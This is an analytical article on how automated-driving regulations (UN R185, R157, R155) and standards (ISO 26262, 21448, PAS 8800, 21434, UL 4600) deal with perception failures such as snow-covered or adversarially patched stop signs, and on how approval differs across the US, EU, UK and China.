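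After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, lists three kinds of report in the draft global regulation: prompt notices of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events, and periodic reports on trends. The cars must also store safety-relevant data. Whether those data would reveal an attack depends on what they include.

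In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in sections 6 and 7 of R185 have no matching provision in section 8, which sets out what authorities should assess, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Some provisions in section 8 also have no matching requirement.

### A careful driver, defined by the manufacturer

R185 requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and free of unreasonable risk. These are two of the four tests of "safe enough", and both leave much open to interpretation. Draft guidance on paragraph 3.2.3(b), in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the careful driver as a "general concept". Under this guidance, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept. They may use different approaches or combine several, and no approach is presumed to be better than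 the others.

A British proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs names two approaches, one using a reference driver and the other using behaviour. An older UN rule for Level 3 lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, shows what a reference driver looks like. It offers two numerical models of a careful driver, and the system should prevent any collision that the modelled driver would have avoided. In one model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, that driver travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on.

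Such a model is useful when a vehicle cuts in but not much help with an altered stop sign, because it starts when the danger becomes visible and assumes that the driver recognises it. It therefore tests reactions and hardly tests perception. A behaviour-based approach would presumably compare the system with a careful driver, who stops at a stop sign even if it has a sticker on it. The manufacturer chooses the approach, and that choice could decide whether altered signs are considered at all.

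Consumer Reports thinks the comparison is sound as a general idea but needs objective criteria, because without them neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can tell whether a car meets it.

### Training data, deception and detection distances

The public summaries of the two regulations do not mention training data or deliberate deception of sensors. Neither topic is among the subjects that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the guidance sent to the forum in November: driving in normal, critical and failure situations, interaction with users, management systems, test environments, safety cases and monitoring. This is weak evidence that the full texts omit these topics, because a short summary can easily leave out a paragraph. The draft global regulation did contain some statement on artificial intelligence, since two industry associations submitted a paper to clarify it in December 2025,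 listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

Governments' proposals for the next version of R185 are better evidence of what is missing. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested adding an "AI Management System" to the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover the life cycle of data and the development, validation and later modification of models. The Dutch presentation says it would bridge a gap between AI and current norms, which suggests that R185 does not already deal with training data in any detail. The new system would regulate AI through company procedures rather than technical requirements, so an auditor could ask how a company chooses its snowy images, but no rule would state how many are enough.

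Japan has raised concerns that end-to-end systems give limited insight into how they make decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. It proposes identifying the issues first, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the text.

A UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate again and have reassessed before releasing it as a controlled update. This is prudent because retraining can introduce new weaknesses, but it also slows fixes, such as retraining a fleet to recognise a newly discovered camouflage. The Dutch proposal is meant to avoid a new approval for each model update.

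Perception thresholds are where R185 differs most from its predecessor. Regulation No. 157 has plenty of fixed numbers. Its text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, sets a minimum following distance of

$$d_{\min} = v\,t$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ a time gap that the regulation sets for each speed. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds and the distance 26.7 metres. The original version, for systems limited to 60 km/h, also required a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, which testers had to verify. For R185 the drafters went the other way. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the new texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records.

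Experts are also still discussing what the car has to detect. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the experts noted that an annex already lists animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts deferred the proposal to a later session.

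### Which standard covers an altered stop sign

Engineers also work to technical standards, which mostly have no legal force but are often used as evidence in a safety case. Each covers a different kind of failure. For example, a detector might miss one stop sign because it is half covered in snow and another because it carries an adversarial patch. If neither sign is on the map, the car fails to stop at either.

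ISO 26262, the oldest of these standards, deals with faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a loose connector that blanks the camera or a programming error that drops every tenth image. It is little help with these two signs, because in both cases the camera recorded the scene correctly and the processor ran the network as designed.

ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but does not perform well enough. It calls for developers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, such as snow on a sign. The developer should then test how often the detector misses snow-covered signs, and improve the detector or keep the car away from snow. The standard does not cover cyberattacks, which fall under other standards. A developer could still use it to address part of that problem by treating graffiti and stickers as ordinary damage to signs, but this would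 do little against a pattern computed to fool the detector.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same thinking to AI components. It covers both the model and the data sets used to train and test it, so the question of whether a training set contains enough examples of snow naturally falls under it. Developers can also use it to record how robust the model should be. It is a "publicly available specification", which is a preliminary document and not yet a full ISO standard.

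ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Under it, engineers list possible attacks and assess how much harm each would cause and how feasible it is. An annex gives an example scoring scheme for feasibility, in which harder attacks get more points. A total of 25 or more counts as "very low" feasibility and 13 or less as "high". The table scores a patch on a stop sign, using illustrative assumptions about a closed commercial system.

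| Factor | Computing a new patch | Printing a published one |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 30 (very low) | 0 (high) |

The same attack goes from the bottom of the scale to the top when someone posts a working pattern. A developer could honestly rate the risk as negligible before launch, but would need to revisit the analysis whenever such a pattern appears. The analysis also might not include the patch at all, because the standard is about protecting a vehicle's electronics and functions, and an attacker who alters a sign never touches the vehicle.

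It is also unclear whether UN Regulation No. 155 legally requires manufacturers to address a patch on a stop sign. The regulation requires them to run a certified cybersecurity management system and assess a list of threats. One listed threat is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. A patch on a stop sign could fit that description, but the example suggests that the drafters had tampering with the car in mind. In September 2026 a UN working party approved a supplement clarifying the regulation's scope.

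UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. It lists many hazards and pitfalls for developers to consider, whatever their cause, and calls for an independent assessor to check the result. Both signs therefore belong in the safety case. But the standard does not set a minimum level of performance, so a developer can satisfy it by arguing that altered signs are too rare to matter, if the assessor accepts that.

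| Standard | Kind of failure | Snow on the sign | Patch on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Weak performance without a fault | Yes | Only as ordinary damage |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | Yes | As a weakness of the model |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on the vehicle | No | If the analysts include it |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Attacks on the vehicle | No | Unclear |
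| UL 4600 | Any hazard, within a safety case | Yes | Yes, with no set threshold |

The engineers responsible for performance are clearly responsible for handling snow. Responsibility for an adversarial patch on a sign is less clear, because the patch causes a perception error but is also a deliberate attack. The perception and security teams, which may be separate departments in a large company, may each leave the problem to the other. A safety case that covers the whole car is the best place to catch this gap, because somebody has to sign the claim that the car stops at stop signs.

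### Approval before launch, or action afterwards

The United States relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. NHTSA intervenes afterwards, through defect investigations and recalls such as those of Waymo's cars. No federal safety standard specifically covers automated driving, though cars still have to meet the general ones. States add their own controls, and California's permits gave the state the power to bar Waymo from its freeways.

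NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. The guidance's 15 possible chapters include safety cases, work zones and testing methods. Neither cybersecurity nor attacks on sensors appears in any of the chapter titles. The agency also wants to renew its crash-reporting rules for three years in what it calls a streamlined form. Consumer Reports wants the rules to include miles driven as well.

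The European Union approves vehicles before they go on the road. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers have used it under a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. In March 2026, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers for a single use, automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring R185 into its own approval system soon after the UN's adoption.

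Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires a vehicle to be authorised as self-driving before it is used as one, and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. The government must publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and inspectors can investigate incidents. When ministers set the timetable, they planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with permits for passenger pilots before then.

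China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions. One requires a Level 4 car that can't continue to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is, and to switch on its hazard lights. Until the standard applies, companies depend on permits for pilot schemes.

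| | Before launch | After launch | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Manufacturer certifies, some states issue permits | Investigations, recalls, state restrictions | Voluntary guidance, comments open until July 2027 |
| European Union | Authority approves the type | Monitoring, recalls, withdrawal of approval | R185, from early 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Government authorises the vehicle | Inspections, suspension | Full system planned for late 2027 |
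| China | Permits for pilot schemes | Recalls, withdrawal of permits | GB 44721, from July 2027 |

Requiring approval before launch comes closest to satisfying the argument that cars should wait until someone has shown them to be safe. But an authority can enforce only the standards it has, and none of these regulatory systems has a published limit on how often a car may miss an altered sign. The American system, by contrast, responds well to problems that show up in crashes or on video, but an attack that nobody has used yet won't show up in either.

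### Safety cases against fixed tests

The UN's approach makes the most sense where technology varies. A fixed test for lidar range would be meaningless for a car that has only cameras, and a test of the list of detected objects would not suit an end-to-end system that may not produce one. Developers may also train their systems to pass a published test. International rules change slowly too. The global regulation took roughly ten years, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so a list of attack patterns fixed at the start would have been out of date long before it became law.

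The drawback is that the manufacturer proposes its own threshold. The 1 percent limit in the stop sign example was based on an assumed 10,000 approaches a year to altered signs. With the other assumptions unchanged, a manufacturer that assumes only 100 approaches, because nobody has ever reported an attack, gets a limit of 100 percent and needs no robustness at all. Either figure can support a coherent safety case. The assessor lacks good data to show that the lower one is wrong, although it could be proved wrong within a week if one pattern for altering signs became popular.

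Mutual recognition makes this more serious. If one country's authority accepts the assumption of 100 approaches, others that apply R185 would normally have to recognise the approval. Authorities compete somewhat for manufacturers' business, so a company might well apply where it expects the easiest questions. Common guidance should reduce the differences between authorities, but guidance that presumes no approach to be better than another can have only a limited effect.

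Consumer Reports worries that if NHTSA adopted safety cases in the United States without independent review, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car is safe enough. R185 provides for review by an authority, but how much that helps depends on whether the reviewers know enough about machine learning to challenge the evidence, and few people outside the manufacturers do.

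Fixed tests can also leave thresholds undefined. The EU's rules for automated valet parking, for example, prescribe scenarios in detail but set no minimum size for the object the car must stop for. Testers put the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path in up to eight kinds of place, such as behind a curve or just past the bottom of a ramp. The rules define that object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies it. A manufacturer that specified a standing child would face an easier test than one that specified a toddler sitting on the ground. The approval authority could object, because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for more scenarios.

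Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. Manufacturers could still argue for their own designs, but every car would also have to pass a few tests with thresholds set by someone else. The public would probably support this. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 59 percent strongly supported a "vision test" for self-driving cars and another 20 percent somewhat supported one. For tests with altered signs, the authority would have to keep the patterns secret and change them often, which is easier with confirmatory tests than with a published regulation.

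The drafting group is expected to produce draft amendments to R185 by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029 under its next mandate, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A new UN task force on sharing test scenarios between countries holds its first meeting on 17 December 2026, and it could in principle pass examples of altered signs found in one country to assessors in another. Until the text of R185 changes, the practical threshold for approval will depend on the first few authorities that receive applications in 2027, and on whether they ask to see the car approach a sign with a sticker on it.
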